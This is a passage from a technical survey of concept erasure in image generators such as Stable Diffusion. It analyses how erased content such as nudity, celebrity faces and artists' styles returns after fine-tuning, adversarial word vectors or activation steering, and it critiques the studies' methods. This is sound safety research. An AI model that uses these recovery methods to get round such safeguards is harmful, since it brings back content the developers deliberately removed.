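| Reconstruction of an input picture | The picture, and control over the noise at each step |

A company that offers its model only through a website can block most of these methods, because users can type prompts and perhaps upload pictures, but they can't enter word vectors or interfere with the denoising.

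Keeping the weights secret may not be enough if users can supply their own starting noise. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which tests erasure with learned word vectors and inverted pictures as well as prompts, reports recovery rates above 90% with an empty prompt when the tester has the weights. When the tester doesn't have them, the rates are still above 50% for most categories if the starting noise comes from inversion. The doubts about inversion apply here too, since the noise may contain much of the picture.

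Once a developer publishes the edited weights, anyone can run nearly all of these tests. This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the original model is public and anyone who wants the erased concept can use that instead. An edit offers real protection only if the developer makes it before the first release and never publishes the original. Outsiders then couldn't run the half-finished-picture test, but they could still search for word vectors, add noise or train a classifier.

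Someone trying to recover a removed concept could also change the weights. Pham and colleagues excluded this from their tests because they considered it trivial to bring a concept back by fine-tuning the edited model on enough pictures of it.

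## Does further training bring the concept back?

Further training often makes an edited model draw the removed concept again, sometimes even when the new pictures are unrelated to it. This is called relearning when the new pictures show the concept and reactivation when they don't. In relearning, the new pictures may only have taught the model the concept again. That hardly explains reactivation, because the model saw no new pictures of the concept.

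### Training on the target itself

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to undo ESD and UCE in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten ImageNet objects and five artists' styles, then retrained the edited models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a personalisation method that people normally use to teach a model about their own dog or face. It ties a rare word to a few pictures of the subject. The other was ESD in reverse, which trains the prediction for the target's name towards

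e(anchor) + γ × (e(target) − e(no text))

where the anchor is something broader, such as a building for a church, and γ sets the strength.

The original model's average detection rate for the ten objects was 74.9%. ESD cut it to 0.5%, after which the reversed method raised it to 76.7% and DreamBooth to 47.0%. UCE cut it to 11.2%, after which the reversed method raised it to 48.8% and DreamBooth to 58.3%. (The paper's text gives 59.03% for the reversed method on UCE, but the ten rates in its table average 48.8%.) Bringing back cassette players took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that both edits leave the model's ability to draw the target largely intact.

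The reversed method is weaker evidence than it looks, because its effect depends on which model supplies the three predictions. In the one-number example, a perfect ESD edit leaves e(target) − e(no text) at −0.3, so adding that difference would push the model further from the target. Adding the original model's difference, +0.3, would restore the target. The paper's notation suggests that the original model supplied the predictions, but Liu and Zhang elsewhere describe the signal as coming from the edited model. If the original model supplied them, the edited model was learning from a model that could still generate the target.

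DreamBooth avoids this problem but trains on pictures of the target. After UCE, it raised the rate for chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.3%, so some of the gain must have come from the pictures. But it lowered the rate for golf balls, which UCE had barely suppressed, from 68.5% to 15.0%. The results for styles are hard to trust. After ESD, DreamBooth raised the CLIP score for Caravaggio from 0.10 to 0.97, though the original model scored 0.23 and even well-matched captions usually score around 0.3.

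### Would a model that never knew the concept learn as fast?

Personalisation methods are designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen, so relearning a removed concept is evidence that the model retained it only if relearning is faster or better than learning it for the first time. Liu and Zhang didn't test for this advantage, which researchers call savings.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) provides a careful test by comparing facts that a model had learned and lost with facts it had never been trained on. Both sets used the same names, possible answers and amount of training. In all three runs, the model relearned the lost facts faster than it learned the new ones. It had no such advantage on facts for which it had first learned a wrong answer, so practice with the same kind of question doesn't explain the result.

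*Lost but not erased* (2026) studied a speech model that had learned German and then switched to another language. The model relearned German faster than the control models did, but lost this advantage when the experimenters replaced its earliest layers.

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compares how quickly edited image generators relearn a removed class with how quickly a retrained reference learns it. The edit continues training on everything except the unwanted class, with an extra term that keeps the updates roughly at right angles to those the unwanted class would cause. After the edit, a model of handwritten digits relearned the digit 1 more slowly than its reference learned it, but a model of faces edited to remove men relearned them faster than its reference. The same method apparently removed one class and only hid the other. Both models were variational autoencoders, which generate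 a picture in one pass instead of denoising it, and both were tiny compared with Stable Diffusion.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) edited language models to forget Korean, or multiplication and division, and measured their relearning speed using full retraining as the baseline. The edited models relearned quickly. New networks trained from random weights to imitate them matched their behavior but relearned substantially more slowly. Models that behave the same way can evidently differ in how much of the removed knowledge they retain.

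Knowledge of other concepts can also speed up relearning. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, suggest that edited models relearn nudity easily partly because they retain related concepts such as skin. A reference model retrained without nudity would also have learned about skin, so it is a better control than an untrained model.

### Nude pictures and harmless ones

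Gao and colleagues also compared relearning with reactivation. They took six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to remove nudity and trained each for 300 steps, once on nude pictures and once on harmless ones. The table shows the share of generated pictures that a detector counted as nude. For the original model, it was 97.2%.

| Edit | Before training | After harmless pictures | After nude pictures |
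|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 3.5% | 6.3% | 33.8% |
| ESD on the whole denoiser, η = 3 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 55.6% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

SDD trains the prediction for the target's name to match the prediction without text. Further training on harmless pictures weakened all six edits, though by only 3 to 17 percentage points. Training on nude pictures weakened them much more, but every model stayed far below the original. Without a retrained reference, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the last two columns comes from new learning and how much from more strongly reactivating knowledge the model already had.

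### A hundred faces that nobody showed the model

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) report the largest reactivation effects and call the phenomenon concept resurgence. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In a second test, they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained on a few dozen pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. They also erased Iron Man and then trained on other characters. Finally, they erased a group of unsafe themes (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment) and then trained on pictures from harmless prompts.

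| Edit | Celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Iron Man | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 35.5% | 0% → 10.0% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 0% → 13.3% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
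| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Some of these edits, such as using SalUn to remove objects, had hardly worked even before the further training. But ESD and EraseDiff had removed most of the celebrities. After these edited models were trained on ten different people, a face recogniser identified the right celebrity in most of their pictures.

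The toy matrix from the account of UCE shows how training on one concept can affect another. The edited matrix is W = (1, 1), so the target (1, 0) gives 1 instead of its original 3. Suppose someone trains on the related concept (0.8, 0.6), whose output the edit had lowered from 3 to 1.4. The smallest change that restores it to 3 gives W = (2.28, 1.96). This also raises the target's output to 2.28, although nobody trained on the target. Training on the unrelated input (0, 1), which already gives the right output, would have changed nothing.

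Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse this kind of overlap in a denoiser that consists of a single matrix. They derive a lower bound on how strongly new training pushes on the erased directions:

push ≥ 2 × σ(t) × √γ

where σ(t) is the amount of noise and γ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased concept. From this they conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. The bound doesn't establish that, because γ is the smallest overlap among all the directions involved in the new training. If even one of them misses the erased concept completely, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

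In the toy case, the matrix has no separate memory of the target, and the correction to a related concept carries over to the target. A similar effect could make an erased celebrity's name produce a glamorous-looking person again, but it couldn't produce a hundred particular faces, because the training pictures didn't show them. Those faces must have come from what was left in the edited model, so the celebrity test is the best evidence that ESD and EraseDiff hide knowledge rather than remove it.

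UCE is the exception in all four tests, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of its weights and used LoRA on the others, a lighter method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They suggest that UCE holds up because it changes only the cross-attention layers, where it maps the target's name directly to a broader concept. This stability doesn't show that the concept was removed, because an edit narrow enough to survive unrelated training can also be narrow enough to bypass. Lu and colleagues found both UCE and ESD-x highly vulnerable when they optimised the input instead of the weights.

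### How unrelated was the training?

Other celebrities are still a somewhat related subject. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) varied how closely the training concept was related to the erased one, training each edited model on ten concepts in turn. When the erased concept was golf balls, these ranged from piano keyboards and yoga mats to golf tees and golf clubs. Another model, Stable Diffusion 3, generated 50 pictures of each, and a classifier removed any that contained the erased concept.

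According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the detection rate for golf balls after ESD-u rose from 0% to 34% after four of the ten concepts and 54% after all ten. The rate rose from 0% to 46% with SalUn, from 0% to 15% with MACE and from 1% to 11% with UCE. It is unclear which four concepts came first, because the supplement describes the order both as increasing similarity to the target and as increasing distance from it.

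For Van Gogh, the rate rose from 8% to 44% with ESD-u and from 31% to 53% with UCE. This is weaker evidence of reactivation, because the training included Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism and "vivid and expressive landscape", which share much of his technique, and the test prompts specified swirling clouds and starry skies as well as his style. Concept ablation had left the rate at 96%, so there was little erasure for further training to reverse.

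Nudity came back most easily. The rate rose from 24% to 73% with ESD, from 16% to 70% with MACE, and from 0% to 61% with Receler. Receler had kept golf balls at 4% and Van Gogh at 13%. Pictures of concepts close to nudity may show a lot of skin even after a classifier has screened them, so the models could have relearned some of the nudity from those pictures.

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design. The erased concepts are guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After the erasure, DreamBooth training teaches the model what one dog looks like, using four photographs and 200 steps. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concept before and after this training.

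| Edit | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

Co-Erasing uses pictures of the target as well as its name, ResAlign simulates later training while making the edit, and SHACE is the method Li and colleagues propose. The effects are much smaller than in the celebrity test, as expected from training on four pictures of a dog. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so the change from 2% to 8% for Van Gogh may be a difference of only three pictures.

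Some of the increase in detected nudity could be bare feet, because the detector's list of exposed body parts includes feet, armpits and bellies, and one of the test prompts asks for an oil painting of full-body women. Even so, UCE's rise from 28% to 54% suggests that its stability with celebrities doesn't extend to nudity, which a model may draw in response to many words that the edit never targeted.

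Training on the dog also made several edits easier to attack. One kind of adversarial prompt succeeded against Co-Erasing's nudity edit 12% of the time before the training and 77% afterwards. However, the success rate of a different attack on ESD's gun edit fell from 47% to 24%.

### Do some attention heads undo the edit?

Li and colleagues trace the recovery to particular attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which run the attention calculation side by side with their own queries, keys and values. To find out which heads change least in ordinary training, Li and colleagues trained the original model on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, using DreamBooth, LoRA and a third method, Custom Diffusion. They compared each head's output before and after:

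similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are the eight main directions in which the head's output varied before and after training. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are completely at right angles. A second measure, |log(new size / old size)|, gives the change in output strength, treating doubling and halving alike. The stable heads are those that keep high similarity and steady strength in all of these runs.

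After the edited models were trained on the dog, their 30 most stable heads produced outputs closer to the original model's than 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads did. Li and colleagues infer that an edit stored in the stable heads is easily lost, because later training tends to preserve and reuse what these heads originally did.

If training hardly changes a head, it should also leave an edit to that head in place. This explanation therefore works only if training moves the head's output back towards the original, perhaps because so much of the model depends on it. Finding that the stable heads are close to their original outputs after training doesn't prove this, since the edit might also have changed them less than other heads. A better test would measure each head's distance from its original output both before and after the training on the dog.

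SHACE, the proposed remedy, freezes the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads while it makes an edit much like ESD, so that other weights have to absorb the change. The gun experiments varied which heads were frozen:

| Heads frozen during the edit | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
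| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

Freezing some heads clearly helps, but on ordinary prompts it hardly matters which ones. Freezing the stable heads works better against adversarial prompts, mostly because the edit was already stronger before the training on the dog. The increases during that training were similar, at 6, 8 and 10 points. These results are better evidence that the remedy works than that the explanation for it is right.

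The benefit seems to last. After 600 training steps on the dog instead of 200, SHACE's rate for guns was still only 8%, and it was 4% with two training methods not used to choose the heads. The edited model learned the dog about as well as an unedited one. Freezing the stable heads also helped plain ESD, lowering its rate for guns after training on the dog from 24% to 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor other parameter edits can guarantee protection against someone who trains directly on the target.

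### What this means for released models

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it for harmless reasons, such as drawing their pet, a product or a house style. A developer who tests an edited model only at release therefore misses the versions many of them will use. With the erasure method MACE, 20 training steps were enough for some erased celebrities to reappear. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects sometimes appeared when the prompt was for something else, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane. This was rare (the highest average rate was 0.77% of 2,000 prompts), but users can't prevent it by choosing their prompts carefully.

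Reactivation mostly affects people who chose the edited copy because they didn't want the erased content. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the user is responsible when fine-tuning unintentionally removes a safeguard, and leave the question open. Before release, a developer could at least fine-tune the edited model on a range of ordinary subjects and then repeat the tests for the erased concept.

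Some developers may prefer to make the model resist retraining. Gao and colleagues simulate training on nude pictures during the edit and adjust the weights so that such training would also damage related abilities, such as drawing women. After 300 steps on harmless pictures, nudity stayed below 8% for all six edits. After 300 steps on nude pictures, it still reached 13% to 49%, compared with 23% to 56% without the defence. A model protected this way relearns slowly because of an added obstacle, so slow relearning alone doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

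## What do the model's internal representations show?

Researchers examining unedited image generators found that much of the information needed to draw a concept lies outside the layers that link words to pictures, so editing those layers can leave that information in place. Researchers have also brought back some erased objects, but few styles or characters, by altering the activations of edited models during generation.

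### Where does a concept sit?

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests one layer at a time with a method called causal tracing. In a clean run, Stable Diffusion draws, for example, a boat in Van Gogh's style. In a corrupted run, random noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh" makes the style disappear. A final run repeats the corrupted one but copies in a single layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. The layer counts as causal if the image matches the caption again, as measured by its CLIP score.

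Many of the denoiser's 70 layers passed this test, but they varied with the kind of content. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mostly didn't matter, while self-attention layers and ResNet blocks (which process neighbouring parts of the picture together) often did. The text encoder had only one causal location, its first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject.

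Even when Basu and colleagues added noise to the vectors for the whole prompt, they could bring the picture back close to the original by replacing certain layers' activations with ones copied from a run that produced the right picture. But a layer may pass this test because information from that run flows through it, even if its weights store nothing about Van Gogh.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked instead for the layers through which words control the picture. They gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name and gave the other layers the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove a style, and a different pair controlled objects. In SDXL it took three of the 70 cross-attention layers for styles and five for objects.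 (In a third generator, DeepFloyd, the controlling layers varied from prompt to prompt.)

The two results are compatible, because a name can affect the image at a few points in the denoiser even if the layers that generate the image are spread throughout it.

### Weights that promote a concept and weights that inhibit it

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, went down to single weights. Their method, CAD, estimates what would happen if a weight were zero:

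score = weight × ∂J/∂weight

J measures how strongly the model expresses the concept. For erasure, it is the squared difference between the model's noise predictions when the prompt is the target's name and when the prompt is empty. If a weight is 0.5 and J rises by 0.04 per unit of that weight, deleting the weight should lower J by about 0.02. This estimate is a linear approximation, but it predicted the effect of random deletions well.

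Deleting the roughly 0.1% of weights with the highest scores cut the detection rate for churches from 76.2% to 1.6% and for French horns from 98.6% to 4.4%. The average rate for the other nine classes fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on which class was targeted. Similar styles seem to share weights, since removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights. This is compatible with the causal tracing results, because CAD deletes a small share of the weights in every linear layer of the denoiser, so the deleted weights are widely spread. They may also not contain the whole concept, because J measures the effect of the target's name. After the deletion, adversarial prompts still brought back churches in 40% to 48% of attempts and parachutes in 46% to 56%.

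CAD also finds weights with negative scores, which seem to suppress a concept. Deleting them from the unedited model raised the detection rate for cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and for chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. If these weights do suppress a concept, an edit could hide it by strengthening them, without changing the weights that promote it. But Nguyen and colleagues found them by checking which deletions would improve the model's noise predictions on five photographs of the target. This is a crude form of training on those photographs, which may explain some of the increase in detection.

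### The other words in the prompt

A concept can also reach the denoiser through the other words in the prompt, which MACE was designed to prevent. In the paper introducing MACE, Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. In CLIP's text encoder, each vector takes in information from the words before it, so the end marker's vector probably put back some information about the puppy. Even so, blocking the word's own vector isn't enough to remove the concept.

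UCE doesn't change the self-attention layers and ResNet blocks that causal tracing identified, so any visual knowledge they hold remains. Lu and colleagues saw a sign of this in their test with half-finished pictures, where Van Gogh's style re-emerged after UCE even in the 5-step version.

That kind of survival follows from the design of the edit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes this point with a toy network that compresses a list of features into a smaller space and then reads them out again. The hidden feature survives when only the readout can change, because the part of the network that forms it stays the same. If that part can change too, training the other outputs can weaken the feature. We therefore can't infer from the layers UCE leaves untouched what remains after an edit such as ESD-u, which changes those layers.

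### Reading activations with a sparse autoencoder

Activations are hard to read directly because a deep layer of Stable Diffusion has 1,280 of them at each location in the picture, and each one helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites these numbers as a longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as fur or wheels.

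*SAeUron* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to suppress concepts while the model is generating. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that these features detect concepts well, but steering with them directly can push activations out of their normal range and spoil the image. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses them to study image classifiers that have been edited to forget a class. It restores the forgotten class's features to test whether the edit deleted or only suppressed them, which avoids retraining a reference model for every edit.

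Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, carried out a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They covered thirteen concepts and six edits: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure, a newer method that here changed only cross-attention layers. The test has five stages:

1. **Check the edit.** The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". A case qualifies if the original model draws a cat only when asked for one and the edited model doesn't draw it at all. Three kinds of scene serve to build the test, one to tune it and one to measure the result.
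2. **Choose where to intervene.** Out of 38 blocks in the denoiser, the researchers pick the three where the original model responds most to the change from "dog" to "cat". One rule favours the most consistent response and another the largest response relative to the block's usual activations. They ran the whole test under each rule.
3. **Train the autoencoders.** Each of the three blocks gets its own, trained only on the original model's activations. At most 32 features can be active at any location.
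4. **Select features.** In each block, they take the ten features that responded most reliably to "cat" in the original model and lost most of that response in the edited one.
5. **Add the response back.** They combine those features, at their original strengths, into one fixed direction per block and add it to the edited model's activations at every location and every step. The prompt and the weights stay the same.

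The score for selecting features is A × (1 − R). A is the size of the average cat–dog difference divided by its standard deviation, and R is the share of that average difference that remains after the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. For example, a feature with an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an A of 4. If the difference after the edit is 0.4, R is 0.2 and the score is 3.2. If the difference is still 1.8, R is 0.9 and the score is 0.4.

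The last stage has a simple form:

new activation = activation + α × direction

The researchers tried values of α from 0.5 to 32 on the tuning scene and kept the best. As a control, they assigned the same thirty strengths to randomly chosen features and added the resulting direction with the same α. They counted a concept as recovered if the real direction beat the random one by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

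### Which concepts came back?

Of the 78 combinations of concept and edit, 11 were excluded because the edit left too few usable cases, mostly by failing to erase the concept. The table shows how often a detector found the target after four of the edits. With the random direction, the detection rate never exceeded 8% in these cases.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
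| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | not tested |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| ASICS logo | 78% | 9% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
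| Stormtrooper | 100% | 78% | 50% | 35% | 31% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |

Across all six edits, objects and nudity met the criterion in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles, characters and logos in 14 of 39. Cats and fire hydrants came back much less after ESD-u than after UCE, which is consistent with the idea that an edit confined to cross-attention, like UCE's, leaves intact more of what the model uses to draw the concept. But bicycles, trucks, Seurat, Stormtroopers and nudity did come back after ESD-u, so changing the other layers does not reliably prevent a concept from returning.

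These rates are on the high side because each one comes from whichever rule for choosing blocks did better on the test pictures. With a single rule, 22 or 37 of the 67 remaining combinations count as recovered, depending on the rule, compared with 40 in the combined table. The recovery rate for bicycles after UCE drops from 100% to 24% under the rule that did worse. Shi and colleagues had also seen some test results before settling parts of the method, and they call all the results exploratory.

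They then repeated the test for cats after UCE on six new kinds of scene, fixing every setting beforehand. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) with the real direction and in none with the random one. The effect is probably real, but 15% is far below 76% and misses the 20-point criterion. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, since the new test kept cases that the original model also got wrong, and that model drew a detectable cat in only 21 of the 48. The earlier test scene for cats also contained only close-ups, which may have made recovery easier.

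The result was even weaker in a small test on FLUX. After an edit to remove English springers, the detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the real direction, 8 with the random direction and 6 with neither.

### Fur without a cat

Some recovered pictures contain only parts of the target. Failed attempts at cats often show fur filling the frame, or an eye and a nose at the edge of the picture. With Spider-Man, the model drew a gloved hand in the web-shooting pose on a plain grey suit. With Pikachu, it added pointed ears and cheek marks to the white animal it had been drawing as a substitute.

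Pictures that pass the detector can still be poor. The test prompts for bicycles also asked for a person. Under the rule that gave 100%, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture, and a detector found a person in only 1% of the results. Under the other rule, it found a person in 98%, but far fewer of those pictures had a bicycle.

The direction worked better for cats erased with UCE. Three people judged 20 pictures from each version of the model, and a majority recognised a cat in 12 made with the real direction, 2 made with the random one and 18 from the original model. In 10 of the 20 pictures made with the real direction, most raters also agreed that the rest of the scene matched the prompt. So the direction can produce a recognisable cat in the requested scene, at least for cats erased with UCE.

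### Does the added direction supply the concept?

The direction comes from the original model, so it could be restoring information that the edit removed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much knowledge the edited model retains.

In one experiment, they added a cat direction from an early version of the test to a model edited with ESD-x, this time while asking for dogs. The detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 for the random direction. When they asked for trucks, it found a cat in only 5 of 40. The direction therefore pushes the picture towards a cat even when the prompt asks for something else, which is more than repairing the broken link between the word "cat" and the picture. It works best when the prompt asks for a similar animal.

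Still, the direction can't specify where parts go, such as ears above eyes, because it combines thirty features at fixed strengths and is the same at every location and every step. When a well-formed cat appears, the edited model must have supplied the arrangement. This is decent evidence that the model kept much of what it needs to draw cats, but some of that could be general knowledge of animals. A model that had lost the concept of a cat might still turn "furry, with pointed ears" into something a detector classifies as a cat.

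A practical control would be to teach a copy of the original model a new character, compute the character's direction from the copy, and add it to the original, which has never seen the character. If the original then drew the character, the concept would have to come from the direction. Adding the cat direction to a retrained reference model would be less practical and wouldn't be conclusive, because a separately trained network would probably represent cats along different directions.

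In an earlier version of the method, the researchers passed the activations of a UCE-edited model through the autoencoders and back without adding anything, and cats returned in 16% to 34% of pictures. This is evidence against the view that the direction alone brings the concept back. It also suggests that the edit is fragile, but it is not clear evidence of that, because the autoencoders had learned from the original model's pictures of cats and dogs and may have pulled the activations back towards them.

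### What a failure to recover means

A low recovery rate applies only to the direction, blocks and strengths that the researchers tried. For Monet after ESD-u, they recovered nothing using thirty selected features, but when they used the average difference across all the activations, the detector found Monet's style in 88% of pictures. For Van Gogh after UCE, the same change raised the rate from 15% to 65%. These pictures had the artists' brushwork but often lacked their composition.

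The choice of features matters just as much. On the 48 new prompts for cats after UCE, picking features with the rule from *SAeUron* gave 21 detections, the same number as the original model. The researchers' own rule gave 8 at the same strength.

Other methods also recovered concepts that this one missed. Learned word vectors, for example, brought back Van Gogh and Pikachu. After ESD-x removed Van Gogh, even copying the original model's activations into the three chosen blocks at every step had no effect. Retraining the weights with the original model as a guide did restore the style, so those blocks were evidently the wrong place to intervene. Shi and colleagues write that a null result never proves the concept is gone.

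### Why do objects return more easily?

Part of the difference comes from the detectors. A picture counts as a Van Gogh only if its score reaches 0.951, which the original model's pictures do only 68% of the time, while the threshold for a cat is 0.25. But the detectors can't explain the results for Pikachu or Kirchner, which they find in 100% and 89% of the original model's pictures.

The form of the direction probably matters more. A cat differs from its paired concept, a dog, in a few features that many pictures share, so changing ten features per block may be enough to recover it. Styles seem to depend on small changes to many features. Under the block-selection rule that recovered more concepts, using all the activations instead of selected features raised the average rate for styles from 24% to 37% but lowered it for objects from 68% to 20%. Rates for characters and logos were low either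 way, at 17% with selected features and 4% with all the activations. They may need a particular arrangement of parts and colours, which a direction that is the same everywhere can't provide. Stormtroopers are an exception, perhaps because white armour is easier to suggest than Pikachu's face.

Seurat's style was the only one that came back reliably, but the recovered pictures may contain little of it beyond his small dots, which a uniform direction is well suited to adding across a picture. When the researchers gave the detector "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the rate for Seurat after UCE fell from 78% to 22%, while the rate for the original model's pictures stayed at 89%. The timing also suggests that the direction mainly restored texture. For most concepts, adding the direction only during the first half of the denoising steps, when large shapes form, preserved most of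 the effect. For Seurat after ESD-x, adding it only in the first half gave a rate of 6%, compared with 88% when it was added only in the second half.

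## Can an edit destroy the knowledge, and at what cost?

Some edits make a concept very hard to recover, but most of them also damage the model's ability to draw other things. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking each edited model to draw the other 12 concepts in their set. A classifier recognised these concepts in 75.0% of the pictures after UCE, 71.7% after RECE, 71.3% after ESD-x and 70.4% after ESD-u. The rate was lower for the three edits that best resisted recovery with an optimised word vector, at 60.4% after task vectors, 52.8% after STEREO and 52.2% after gradient ascent.

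Lu and colleagues give no rate for the unedited model on this test, but in another of their tests it generated the requested concept 78.0% of the time. Compared with that figure, the rate is about 3 percentage points lower with UCE and about 26 points lower with gradient ascent.

However, the damage to other concepts doesn't depend only on how thoroughly an edit erases the target. Word vectors brought the target back less than half as often after ESD-u as after ESD-x, yet ESD-u preserved the other concepts almost as well. Task vectors and STEREO were equally resistant to word vectors, but task vectors scored 7.6 points higher on the other concepts. These figures also depend on how strongly Lu and colleagues applied each edit. For most concepts, they stopped gradient ascent after 60 updates because a longer run does more general damage.

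Most of the concepts in this test have little in common. Drawing a church, for example, shouldn't require knowledge of golf balls. If erasing one damages the other, the likely cause is a crude edit rather than a deep connection between them, though closely related concepts are a harder case. Lu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stronger edits change the model's probabilities so aggressively that they accidentally distort other concepts.

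### Do shared parts make the damage unavoidable?

A cat has fur, whiskers, pointed ears and a certain build, and the model needs most of these features to draw tigers and foxes. If an edited model can still draw all of them and combine them freely, some input should make it draw a cat. To prevent this, an edit would have to damage the model's ability to draw the features or to combine them.

For a single matrix, this argument is exact. Take the toy matrix from the account of UCE, W_old = (3, 1), and suppose a developer wants to erase (0.8, 0.6) while preserving both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the original matrix preserves both outputs, so the target's output has to stay at 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. In general, no edit to a matrix can change its output for a target that is a weighted sum of preserved inputs. The word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so an edit that preserves a short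 list of unrelated concepts can still change the target's output substantially, but one that preserves a long list of close relatives may be able to change it very little.

Something similar seems to happen in whole models. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion and varied the list of concepts that the edit had to preserve. With no list, the cat disappeared, but pictures of similar animals came out distorted. Listing a house, an elephant and a boat didn't help. Listing tigers, panthers and other similar animals improved their pictures, though not to their original quality, and the cat gradually came back. Amara and colleagues illustrate this with example pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

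The argument is weaker for a whole network than for one matrix, because a network can respond to a combination of features differently from how it responds to each of them. Models that never learned a concept show that having its component features isn't always enough to produce it. The small model trained without one handwritten digit had learned strokes and curves from the other nine, but searches for a word vector did badly on the missing digit. Blank Canvas Diffusion had learned colour and texture, but such searches failed on Van Gogh's style. So for at least some concepts, there are weights that keep the component features without the concept, even if current edits don't produce them.

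The answer therefore depends on the target concept. An edit can't remove red cars from a model that can still draw other cars and make any object red. A particular face or an artist's style is a better candidate, because drawing it takes some specific information that other concepts don't supply. Nudity is probably somewhere in between, since a model that can draw skin, bodies and swimwear already has much of the knowledge required.

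### How badly do similar concepts suffer?

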